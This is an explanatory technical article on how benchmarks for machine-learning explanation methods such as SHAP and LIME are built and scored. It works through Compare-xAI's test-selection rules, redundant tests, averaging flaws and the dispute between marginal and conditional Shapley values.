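# Why benchmarks for explanation methods are hard to compare and debug: redundant tests, contested ground truth and the Shapley-value dispute

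## What explanation methods compute and how they are tested

An explanation method is an algorithm that identifies which parts of the input drove a particular prediction by a machine-learning model. Banks, hospitals and fraud teams want such explanations because their most accurate models are usually neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and people can't tell from the parameters why these models made a prediction. Dozens of explanation methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tests for comparing the methods. Benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because several tests in one benchmark can detect the same underlying fault, and researchers dispute what the correct explanation is even for models with two or three inputs. Much of that dispute is about whether the Shapley value,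 a rule from game theory for dividing credit, describes causes.

Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input, or "feature", a number for its contribution to the prediction. Suppose a lender's model uses features such as income, loan size, years in the current job and any earlier default to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. If the average estimate is 22% and one applicant's is 40%, an attribution splits the 18-point gap among the features, perhaps +12 for a loan that is large relative to income, +9 for an earlier default and −3 for a long spell with one employer. These numbers describe the model, not the applicant. If the model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, a faithful attribution (one that accurately reflects what the model does on this input) gives postcode a large number, even if postcode is a poor basis for the estimate.

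*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which approximates each feature's Shapley value, its average added contribution over all the orders in which the features can be introduced. LIME generates many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions on them, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Gradient-based maps show how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel or word changes slightly. Some variants, such as Integrated Gradients, add up these slopes along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

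Explanation methods can produce numbers in different units. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran SHAP and LIME on one model that predicts income from census data. SHAP's numbers were in units of probability and summed to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. At the settings Patel used, LIME's numbers were slopes that gave the change in output per standard deviation of the feature.

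### The Shapley value on a two-symptom model

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in the early 1950s for players who earn something together and have to divide it. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, the rule for what the model's output counts as when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in the full set $N$, feature $i$ gets

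$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the known features $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average contribution of feature $i$ over all orderings.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

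- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the prediction and the output with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if the value function is a sum of two value functions, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

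Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP from a closely related result, and uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal. But the attributions are unique only for a given value function $v$. The axioms don't specify how $v$ should fill in the unknown features. A marginal value function draws them from the data at large, while a conditional one uses values that fit the known features, and the two can give different attributions for the same prediction. The two value functions are equal when the features are independent, so the standard worked example assumes independence.

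That example comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). A small decision tree outputs a disease risk of 80 if the patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. Each symptom is present in half the patients, independently of the other. Before we know anything about the patient's symptoms, the expected output is 20, since one patient in four scores 80. If we know only that the patient has one of the symptoms, the expected output is 40, since half of those patients also have the other. If we know that the patient has both, it is 80.

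| Order in which the symptoms become known | Cough adds | Fever adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, then fever | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Fever, then cough | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each symptom gets 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 gives back the prediction of 80.

Lundberg and colleagues then changed the model so that a cough always adds 10 to the output. The prediction for a patient with both symptoms rises to 90 and the average output to 25. Linearity and the dummy axiom imply that the extra term changes only the cough's Shapley value. The term adds 10 when the patient is known to have a cough and 5 on average, so the cough's value rises by the difference of 5 to 35, while the fever's stays at 30. The two values sum to 65, the difference between 90 and 25.

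An older technique, the Saabas method, follows the tree's branches and credits each split with the resulting change in expected output, so it considers only one ordering of the features. The first tree splits on fever first, and the cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first, and the cough gets 25, even though this tree relies more on the cough. Lundberg and colleagues call this inconsistency. It is a defect because it makes it impossible to tell from the credits which of two features matters more.

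They also described the first tree to 34 people recruited online, who were not selected for machine learning expertise, and asked them to split the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was the equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. This is some evidence that Shapley values match intuition when two features play identical roles, which is about the easiest case, but little evidence about models where the roles differ or the features overlap.

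In practice most SHAP values are estimates. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, samples them. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm. Patel's model had 12 features and therefore 4,096 feature sets. Each explanation used 1,500 samples, averaged over 40 background rows that supplied values for the absent features, and took about 2.5 seconds. Repeated runs on the same input gave somewhat different numbers, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. A strange-looking attribution can therefore come from the definition of SHAP values or from the sampling, and anyone debugging an explanation method has to separate the two.

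### Methods disagree about the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met conflicting explanations. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers across methods, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy weighed in favour of the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

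Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six agreement scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to hold the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The remaining two compare the order of a whole set of features. They then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based ones) to six models across four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs.

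For a neural network on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked near the top tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. On news sentences, with $k$ set to 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which used the same image segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

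Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for the defendants' data, with only seven features, KernelSHAP covered all 128 feature sets. For the defendants, the team compared the top five features out of seven. Two random picks of five from seven share 71% of their members on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 there is about what chance would produce. Rank agreement, on the other hand, can overstate disagreement because it counts a near miss as a complete miss. Softer versions of the scores showed slightly less disagreement.

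In a second study, 25 practitioners and researchers, 12 of them from the original interviews, compared pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and Gradient times Input, a gradient-based method, in 7.0%. Their reasons were mostly general: a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or don't know what to do, is therefore 12 people out of 14. The sample is small, but it's hard to see what better procedure the participants could have followed.

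More recent work finds the same thing with newer models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, August 2026) applies SHAP and LIME to a loan-default model built from 32,581 applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but two random picks of ten from the model's 17 input columns would share about six. They agreed only weakly on the order (Kendall's tau of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and with a p-value of 0.18, even that agreement could be chance. The rankings are averaged over applicants, so the methods may well differ more on single predictions.

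Disagreement between explanation methods can also change a conclusion about the models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares three networks that classify chest X-rays about equally well, measuring how much of each heat map survived a second phase of training. With LayerCAM, a gradient-based method, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another gradient-based method, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64.

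Some explanation methods agree closely. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM produced nearly the same ranking (tau of 0.93), while DeepSHAP differed from the other methods. Krishna and colleagues likewise found strong agreement between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. But SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input, so this agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Choosing the method that agrees with the most others would favor methods with many close variants, so the choice needs a standard that doesn't come from the methods themselves.

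### What a test consists of

A test has a dataset, a model to explain, and a metric, the formula that scores the explanation. Most tests also have a ground truth, the explanation counted as correct. In a test of the cough-and-fever model, the data are the four kinds of patient, the ground truth for a patient with both symptoms is 30 for each symptom, and the metric might be the mean squared error. For that patient, the Saabas method gives 20 to the fever and 40 to the cough, an error of 100. This is a functional test, which checks a single requirement on a simple model. A portability test uses a realistic model and dataset that pose several difficulties at once.

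Ground truth usually comes from one of three places. A test designer can derive it from a formula, as above. This works well for models simple enough to write down, but the formula involves choices, such as the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee showed that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose such a model adds 2 points of risk per year of age and the average patient is 40. SHAP then gives a 50-year-old patient 20 points for age, while a designer who uses an age of zero as the baseline would get 100. Both calculations are correct, but a method that gives one answer will fail a test built on the other.

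Benchmark designers can also plant a pattern in the data. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark modelled on software unit tests, pastes geometric shapes or dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and measures how much of the attribution lands on the pasted object. But a trained model may have found some other cue, in which case a faithful explanation highlights that cue instead and scores lower. Regions marked by human experts have the same problem, but worse. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), Grad-CAM's maps of blood smears overlapped well with the parasites that annotators had marked (0.79 and 0.73 for two species), while Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP overlapped with one another by only 0.58 on average. For one detection, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the image. Either the map was wrong or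 the model had used the artefact, and we can't tell which from the annotation.

The third source is the model's reaction to changes in its input. One can remove the features an explanation ranks highest and see how far the prediction moves, or alter the input in many small ways and compare the actual changes in the prediction with those the attribution implies. Lee and colleagues use a metric of the second kind, infidelity, for models that compute logical formulas, for which they supply no ground-truth attribution. The approach needs no agreed correct attribution and works on any model one can query, so it is popular for realistic models. Its drawback is that altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with no income and a large approved mortgage. KernelSHAP and LIME also rely on such inputs when they splice one person's features into another's record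 or change each feature independently. A test that alters inputs in the same way may therefore miss errors that these inputs cause in the methods it is judging.

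## Compare-xAI: choosing tests that fail for one reason each

Small tests such as the cough-and-fever model are scattered over dozens of papers, most of which introduce a new explanation method and show an older one failing. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collects these tests into one benchmark and sets rules for which ones to keep. The rules address three problems. Many published tests are portability tests, which mix several difficulties and so make methods hard to compare. Some tests are redundant, because a paper may show the same failure on several models to show that it is common. Researchers also dispute the ground truth of some tests.

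### What a failed test tells a developer

Belaid and colleagues borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where a tester runs a program from end to end without looking inside it and checks one thing the user needs. The same test therefore works on any explanation method, whether it fits a linear model, follows gradients or traverses a tree. However, a failure counts against the method as a whole. KernelSHAP, for example, picks feature sets, fills in the unknown features, queries the model and fits attributions to its outputs. If the attributions are wrong, the fault could lie in any of these steps, or in a model that never learned the intended formula.

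In Compare-xAI's results, TreeSHAP, the fast exact algorithm for tree models, scored 64.0% on the fidelity tests, which check whether an explanation reflects the model. The benchmark's implementation of exact Shapley values scored 100%. The gap might come from how TreeSHAP fills in unknown features, a bug, luck or a difference in the tests (TreeSHAP completed 11 and the exact version 12), and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

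A low score is even harder to diagnose when the model is realistic. Suppose KernelSHAP and LIME both explain a lender's 40-feature model badly. KernelSHAP might go wrong because it queries the model on impossible applicants, and LIME because its linear approximation fits poorly near an income cut-off. Both get a low score, but KernelSHAP needs better fill-in values and LIME needs a smaller neighbourhood. Belaid and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that use real-world tasks. Their milder complaint about XAI-Bench, which uses synthetic data, is that it's hard to tell whether a low score reflects the particular test or a general sensitivity to the data distribution.

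A functional test makes a failure easier to trace because it contains only one difficulty. The failure doesn't point to a line of code, but it identifies the requirement that the method violated. A developer can often find the cause by changing one thing, such as how common a feature is, and running the test again. XAI-Units, the later benchmark by Lee and colleagues, goes further by using models whose internal mechanism is known in advance.

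### One cause, one test

The main selection rule is that each test should target a single user requirement, so that no method fails several tests for the same reason. Belaid and colleagues illustrate the rule with two counterexamples from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). With a conditional value function, Shapley values break the dummy axiom in one counterexample and linearity in the other.

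Both counterexamples use the same tiny dataset with two features, $x$ and $y$. Almost all rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and very few are (5, 5). The first model outputs $y^2$. At (5, 5) the output is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so the attributions must sum to 22.5. In this dataset $x$ equals 5 only when $y$ does, so learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5. Whichever feature comes first in the ordering therefore gets the whole 22.5. Averaged over the two orderings, each feature gets 11.25, which is a large attribution for $x$ because the model never uses it.

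For linearity, take the model $y^2 + x$. Its output at (5, 5) is 30 and its average is 3.5, and by the same reasoning each feature gets half of the gap, 13.25. Now explain the two terms separately, each as a model with a single feature. The model $y^2$ gives $y$ an attribution of 22.5, and the model $x$ gives $y$ nothing, so the parts add up to 22.5 instead of 13.25. This looks like a new defect, but it's the old one again. If both features are available when explaining each term, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which does add up to 13.25. The mismatch arises only because credit leaks between features that occur together. Belaid and colleagues trace both failures to the effect of the data distribution, and they implemented the dummy test and left out the linearity test. (One of their tables still lists the linearity counterexample among the shortlisted tests, but the appendix that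 describes the tests doesn't.)

Redundant tests distort a comparison most when someone averages the results. Suppose a benchmark has five tests and methods fail three of them for the same reason. Method A fails those three and method B fails the other two.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests with one shared cause | fails all three | passes all three |
| Two unrelated tests | passes both | fails both |
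| Share passed, counting five tests | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share passed, merging the three into one | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The methods are the same in both counts, so the winner depends on how many versions of one weakness the benchmark includes. I expect this to hurt popular methods most. SHAP has attracted more critics than most of its rivals, so a benchmark that draws only on published tests, as Compare-xAI does, will tend to include many variants of SHAP's failures and few of other methods' failures.

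Merging tests assumes that every cause of failure matters equally. A lender whose features are strongly correlated has good reason to give more weight to failures caused by correlation. Two tests can also share a cause for one method but not for another. MAPLE, which combines local linear models with ensembles of decision trees, scored 0 on the unused-feature test and 100% on the tests of the data distribution, so for MAPLE these tests can't share a cause. Belaid and colleagues removed redundant tests by hand. Keeping them and giving each group one vote would preserve more information, though someone would still have to choose the groups.

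### Patterns instead of exact values

Belaid and colleagues also excluded debatable tests, in which two opposite explanations could both be correct for the same data and model. They required the expected answer to be a pattern, such as "these two features are equal" or "this one ranks first", and never an exact set of numbers.

In the cough-and-fever test, for instance, a method gets full marks if it assigns the two symptoms equal importance and no marks if their importance differs by more than one unit. In the variant where a cough adds 10, the method has to rank the cough above the fever. Another test uses the model "A and (B or C)". A method gets full marks for ranking A first, half marks for ranking it second and none for ranking it last.

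Testing for patterns avoids some of the disputes about ground truth. If a designer's baseline gives age an attribution of 100 and SHAP gives it 20, both satisfy the pattern "age is positive". The same pattern can also test both LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares of the prediction.

But a method can match these patterns without explaining anything. A method that gives every feature zero, whatever the model, passes five of the eight tests described in the preprint's appendix, by the scoring rules there. It gives the cough and the fever equal importance, as one test requires. It also passes both tests on the model $x_0 + x_1$, which require equality, and the test for an unused feature, which requires zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the score is the share of always-black edge pixels that the method marks as irrelevant, so it scores 100%. The benchmark includes a random explanation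 as a control, but random numbers are almost never equal or exactly zero, so the control doesn't reveal this problem. A simple fix would be to pair every test that requires equality or zero with one that requires a difference, as the benchmark already does with its two cough-and-fever tests.

### Scoring levels and results

Compare-xAI reports results at three levels of detail. Researchers get one score between 0 and 1 for each test. Practitioners get averages for five categories: fidelity, fragility (whether someone can manipulate the explanation), stability (whether the explanation changes too much when the data or model change slightly), simplicity, and stress (whether the method copes with large inputs). Laypeople get a single "comprehensibility" score, the average of the five categories.

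Belaid and colleagues define comprehensibility as the effort needed to reach a correct interpretation. Each failed test means extra work for the user, who may have to run the method several times, adjust the data or check for tampering. Redundant tests are a mistake under this definition because one workaround handles all failures with the same cause, yet the average score counts each failure as separate work.

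The preprint covers more than 16 methods and 22 tests, but a method was eligible for only 12.3 tests on average. No method passed all its tests. Half of the overall scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85, which Belaid and colleagues attribute to most of the methods working by permuting features. The median method failed 17.6% of its tests (a score below 0.05) and partly failed 38.7% (a score from 0.05 up to 0.95). For a method with 12 tests, that's about two failures and four or five partial failures. The partial band is wide enough to include both near misses and near passes. The average gap between a method's best and worst category was 71.9 percentage points, so two methods with similar overall scores can have very different weaknesses.

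Fragility was the worst category for the Shapley-based methods that can explain any model. The test uses records of criminal defendants in Florida and a model rigged to hide its bias. The model uses race when the input is a real record from the dataset and behaves fairly on any other input. Methods that alter the input mostly query the model with artificial records, so they mostly get its fair outputs. KernelSHAP scored 11.1% and LIME scored 0. I think this test follows the selection rules best of the eight, because it isolates one weakness and nobody disputes that the model uses race on the real defendants.

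The result of the unused-feature test was more surprising. The test is based on a counterexample showing that Shapley values with a conditional value function can credit a feature that the model ignores, and Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. KernelSHAP still scored 100% in the simplicity category, where this is the only test that the appendix describes. This is because the SHAP software approximates the conditional value function with the marginal one, which gives unused features zero, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The software therefore avoids this flaw in the published definition, and you could only find this out by running the code.

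The published version of *Compare-xAI* (2023) is smaller than the preprint, with 13 methods, 11 tests and four categories. It drops the simplicity category and counts the unused-feature test towards fidelity, alongside three other tests. In the preprint's appendix, the unused-feature test was the only one under simplicity and so determined a fifth of the overall score. If the overall score is still a plain average of the categories, the test's weight fell to a sixteenth, although the test itself didn't change. Belaid and colleagues describe the benchmark as dynamic, with results that change as people add methods and tests, but Good First Issue's listing of the project's code, *Karim-53/Compare-xAI*, dates the last change to January 2024.

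### Two features that add up

Belaid and colleagues give the causal explanation of SHAP values as an example of a debatable test, citing a paper by Janzing and colleagues. But they also take two of the eight tests in their appendix from the same paper, and describe them as demonstrating "the effect of data distribution / causal inference".

Both tests train a tree model on 10,000 rows to compute $x_0 + x_1$, where each feature is 0 or 1. A method gets full marks if it gives the two features the same importance. In one test the features are independent but unevenly distributed, and in the other they are evenly distributed but dependent. The appendix doesn't state the probabilities, so suppose for the uneven test that $x_0$ is 1 in 90% of rows and $x_1$ is 1 in 50%.

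For the input (1, 1), the output is 2. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Learning only that $x_0 = 1$ raises it to 1.5, and learning only that $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 1.9.

| Order in which the features become known | $x_0$ adds | $x_1$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$, then $x_1$ | 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| $x_1$, then $x_0$ | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 | 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5 |
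| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The features are independent, so marginal and conditional value functions give the same result. Averaged over the whole dataset, the sizes of the attributions are still unequal, at 0.18 for $x_0$ and 0.5 for $x_1$. A program that computes these Shapley values exactly will therefore not give the two features equal importance.

Researchers dispute whether that is an error. Sundararajan and Najmi used nearly the same example (their features take the values 1 and 2) and called the unequal shares a violation of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Replacing each absent feature with a fixed baseline of 0 would give each feature a share of 1. Janzing and colleagues discussed the example and disagreed, arguing that a value further from its average contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average prediction, and that a value exactly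 at its average contributes nothing.

I think both positions are coherent because they answer different questions. Equal shares describe how the model combines its inputs, while unequal shares explain why this prediction is unusual. If 90% of a lender's applicants have a bank account, having one does little to explain why an applicant scored above average, even if the model gives it as many points as a rarer advantage. So two opposite explanations could both be correct for the same data and model, which is what the rule against debatable tests was meant to exclude. The test counts Sundararajan and Najmi's answer as correct, but cites Janzing and colleagues, who argued for the other answer.

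The benchmark's scores fit this reading. Exact Shapley values scored 84.3% for stability, a category in which the appendix lists only these two tests. They would get about that score by passing the dependent test and earning about two thirds of the marks on the uneven one, although the category average can't confirm this. LIME scored 99.7% and MAPLE scored 100%. Both fit linear models, and the slope of $x_0 + x_1$ is 1 for each feature however the data are distributed. LIME's lead of about 15 points over exact Shapley values probably reflects a different definition of importance and is weak evidence of which method is more accurate.

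The dependent test has a different problem. It adds very little about how Shapley-based methods handle dependence, which is what it was supposed to test. If two binary features are each 1 in half of the rows, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be equally common, however strong the dependence. Swapping the features then leaves both the data and the model unchanged, so marginal Shapley values give the two features equal credit at (1, 1), and so do conditional Shapley values. The test can still catch a method that credits features in a fixed order, like the Saabas method, but the original cough-and-fever test already does.

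The MNIST test also has a less certain ground truth than Belaid and colleagues suggest. They reason that a network learns not to rely on edge pixels, because these are black in every image. But if black is coded as zero, the training images don't change the weights on these pixels, which stay at their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Lighting up an edge pixel would then change the output. Zero is the right attribution if you only consider real digits, and methods that fill in pixels from the data give that answer. A method that switches edge pixels on could correctly report that they affect the output.

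### Single runs, default settings and averages

Compare-xAI runs each experiment once, without fixing the random seed, and uses every method's default settings. Belaid and colleagues cite research in which data scientists misused interpretability tools and trusted them without fully understanding them, and they chose this setup so that the scores would reflect what such users would get. They add that no standard procedure exists for tuning explanation methods.

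Testing methods with their default parameters is reasonable if you are choosing a package and don't plan to tune it. It's less useful if you want to know whether the method behind the package is sound. About half of the methods have at least one on/off parameter, and Belaid and colleagues accept that tuning would change some of the scores. A failure may therefore come from a poor default that a user could fix in one line of code.

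Single runs also add noise. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, yet it scored slightly higher on stability than the exact calculation (85.6% against 84.3%), presumably by chance. The preprint has no error bars, on the grounds that averaging over many tests keeps the benchmark stable. This is plausible for fidelity, where the appendix lists three tests, some of which may count twice because they check both a single prediction and the model as a whole. It's much less plausible for fragility, where one run of one test determines a fifth of the overall score. The random explanation scored 50% on fragility, better than KernelSHAP, LIME and MAPLE.

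The averaging has another problem. This table shows the category scores for five of the preprint's methods, the overall score the preprint reports for each, and the plain average of each method's category scores.

| Method | Fidelity | Fragility | Stability | Simplicity | Stress | Reported overall | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
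| KernelSHAP | 100 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100 | 100 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 100 | 11.1 | 84.3 | 100 | none | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| MAPLE | 60.0 | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| Random explanation | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 |

The reported scores for LIME, MAPLE and the random explanation match the average only if you leave out the zeros, probably because the code treated a zero as a missing score. LIME has the highest reported score of the 12 methods in the preprint's results table, but it drops to eighth when its zero on the fragility test is included. With zeros left out, LIME would have had a lower overall score if it had scored 5% on that test instead of 0%.

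The same averaging rule inflates the score of the method that gives every feature zero. If we count each of the appendix's eight tests once and treat ties as failures, this method's plain average is about 67%, slightly above the 66.1% of SAGE, a serious Shapley-based method. If we drop its score of zero for fragility, as the reported scores seem to do, its average rises to 83%, higher than LIME's.

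Scores that really are missing also distort comparisons. Exact Shapley values have no stress score, probably because MNIST images have 784 pixels, far too many for an exact calculation. KernelSHAP scored 100% on stress, which accounts for nearly all of its lead over the exact calculation. On the four categories that both completed, KernelSHAP averages 74.2% and the exact calculation 73.9%. A method that would have done badly on the missing tests gains by not running them. Comparing two methods only on the tests that both completed would remove this distortion, and researchers can do so with the per-test scores that Compare-xAI provides.

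## Two identical features: which Shapley value is the right answer?

Suppose a model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_2$ regardless of $x_1$. In the data, both features are 1 in half of the rows and both are 0 in the other half. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0.5 on average, so the two attributions must add up to the difference, 0.5. The Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$ with a marginal value function, and 0.25 each with a conditional one. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which pair is right, and anyone who builds a test with correlated features has to choose between them, knowingly or not.

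Janzing and colleagues worked through the same example with the two features swapped. The value functions differ on only one of the four feature sets, the one in which $x_1$ is known and $x_2$ isn't. The marginal value function sets $x_1$ to 1 and draws $x_2$ from all the rows. The model's output is 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so the average is 0.5. The conditional value function uses only the rows in which $x_1$ is 1, and $x_2$ is also 1 in all of these, so its value is 1.

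| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values follow from the two orders in which the features can become known.

| Order | Marginal: $x_1$ adds | Marginal: $x_2$ adds | Conditional: $x_1$ adds | Conditional: $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
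| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Exact duplicates are uncommon in real datasets, but weaker correlation produces a smaller version of the same effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derived a formula for a linear model with two correlated features. In this example, the formula gives $x_1$ a value equal to a quarter of the correlation, which is 0.25 for exact copies, 0.15 for a correlation of 0.6, and 0 for independent features.

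### The case for (0, 0.5)

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal answer with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. The true features may depend on one another, but the output depends only on those numbers, and we can change one number without changing the others. To find out what $x_1$ contributes, we should therefore set it to 1 and let $x_2$ vary as it usually does. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, this is an intervention, and the average output under it is the marginal value function. In the example, setting $x_1$ never changes the output, so $x_1$ gets 0. Someone who sees that $x_1$ is 1 can predict the output, but only because $x_2$ must then be 1 as well.

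The argument covers only how the program gets from its inputs to its output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. It also implies that the marginal approximation in the SHAP software is right and that Lundberg and Lee's published definition is wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

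Sundararajan and Najmi reject (0.25, 0.25) because it breaks the dummy axiom, as in their $y^2$ example. They apply the axiom to the model, so a feature that can never change the output must get zero. Shapley's own axiom applies to the value function, and (0.25, 0.25) satisfies it. Under the conditional value function, $x_1$ adds 0.5 when it comes first, so it isn't a dummy. Janzing and colleagues draw the same distinction and argue that we care about whether the model depends on the feature.

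Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in ordinary data. Their linear model, fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. Conditional values computed directly from the rows are also very sensitive to noise. Adding a tiny amount of noise is enough to make every patient's value unique for each feature. Any one feature then identifies the patient, so all ten get equal attributions. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

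They also show that "the Shapley value" of a prediction could mean at least half a dozen things. Researchers have retrained the model on every subset of features, averaged over rows that match the known features, and replaced unknown features with a fixed baseline or with values from a random row. On the duplicate features, a baseline of (0, 0) gives a third answer, (0, 1). Even "marginal" is ambiguous. For the model $x_1 \times x_2$ on the same data, the average output is 0.5 if we draw whole rows and 0.25 if we draw each feature separately, so the attributions at (1, 1) add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which calls the separate draws joint-marginal, reports that analysts found the resulting explanations the clearest. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless, and they prove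 a new one for the fixed-baseline version, which needs two extra axioms.

### The case for (0.25, 0.25)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats $v(S)$ as an estimate of the prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest squared error. Someone who knows that the two features in this dataset are identical and learns that $x_1$ is 1 should expect an output of 1. The marginal value function gives 0.5 because it ignores the dependence between the features.

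The marginal calculation also gets the 0.5 by querying the model at (1, 0), a combination that never occurs. The query does no harm here because the model outputs $x_2$ everywhere, but training on this data does not constrain a model's output at (1, 0). If the model output 10 there and $x_2$ everywhere else, its predictions on real rows would be the same, but the marginal value of knowing $x_1$ would rise from 0.5 to (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and the marginal Shapley values would become 2.5 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The conditional Shapley values would stay at 0.25 each.

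Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that models with identical behaviour on the data should get identical explanations. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie, and many formulas agree everywhere on it but differ elsewhere. In the example, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 \times x_2$ agree on every row. Their marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), while the conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for all three.

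They also ran an outlier-detection experiment with 10,000 synthetic points and 20 features. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value. In an outlier, the first five features are readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The detector found every outlier. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, and the conditional ones were wrong far less often. This is better evidence than most in the dispute, because the ground truth doesn't come from either value function. But that ground truth is about why a point is unusual in the data, so a defender of marginal values could reply that the detector really does respond to spliced points in this odd way and that the attributions were correct about its behaviour.

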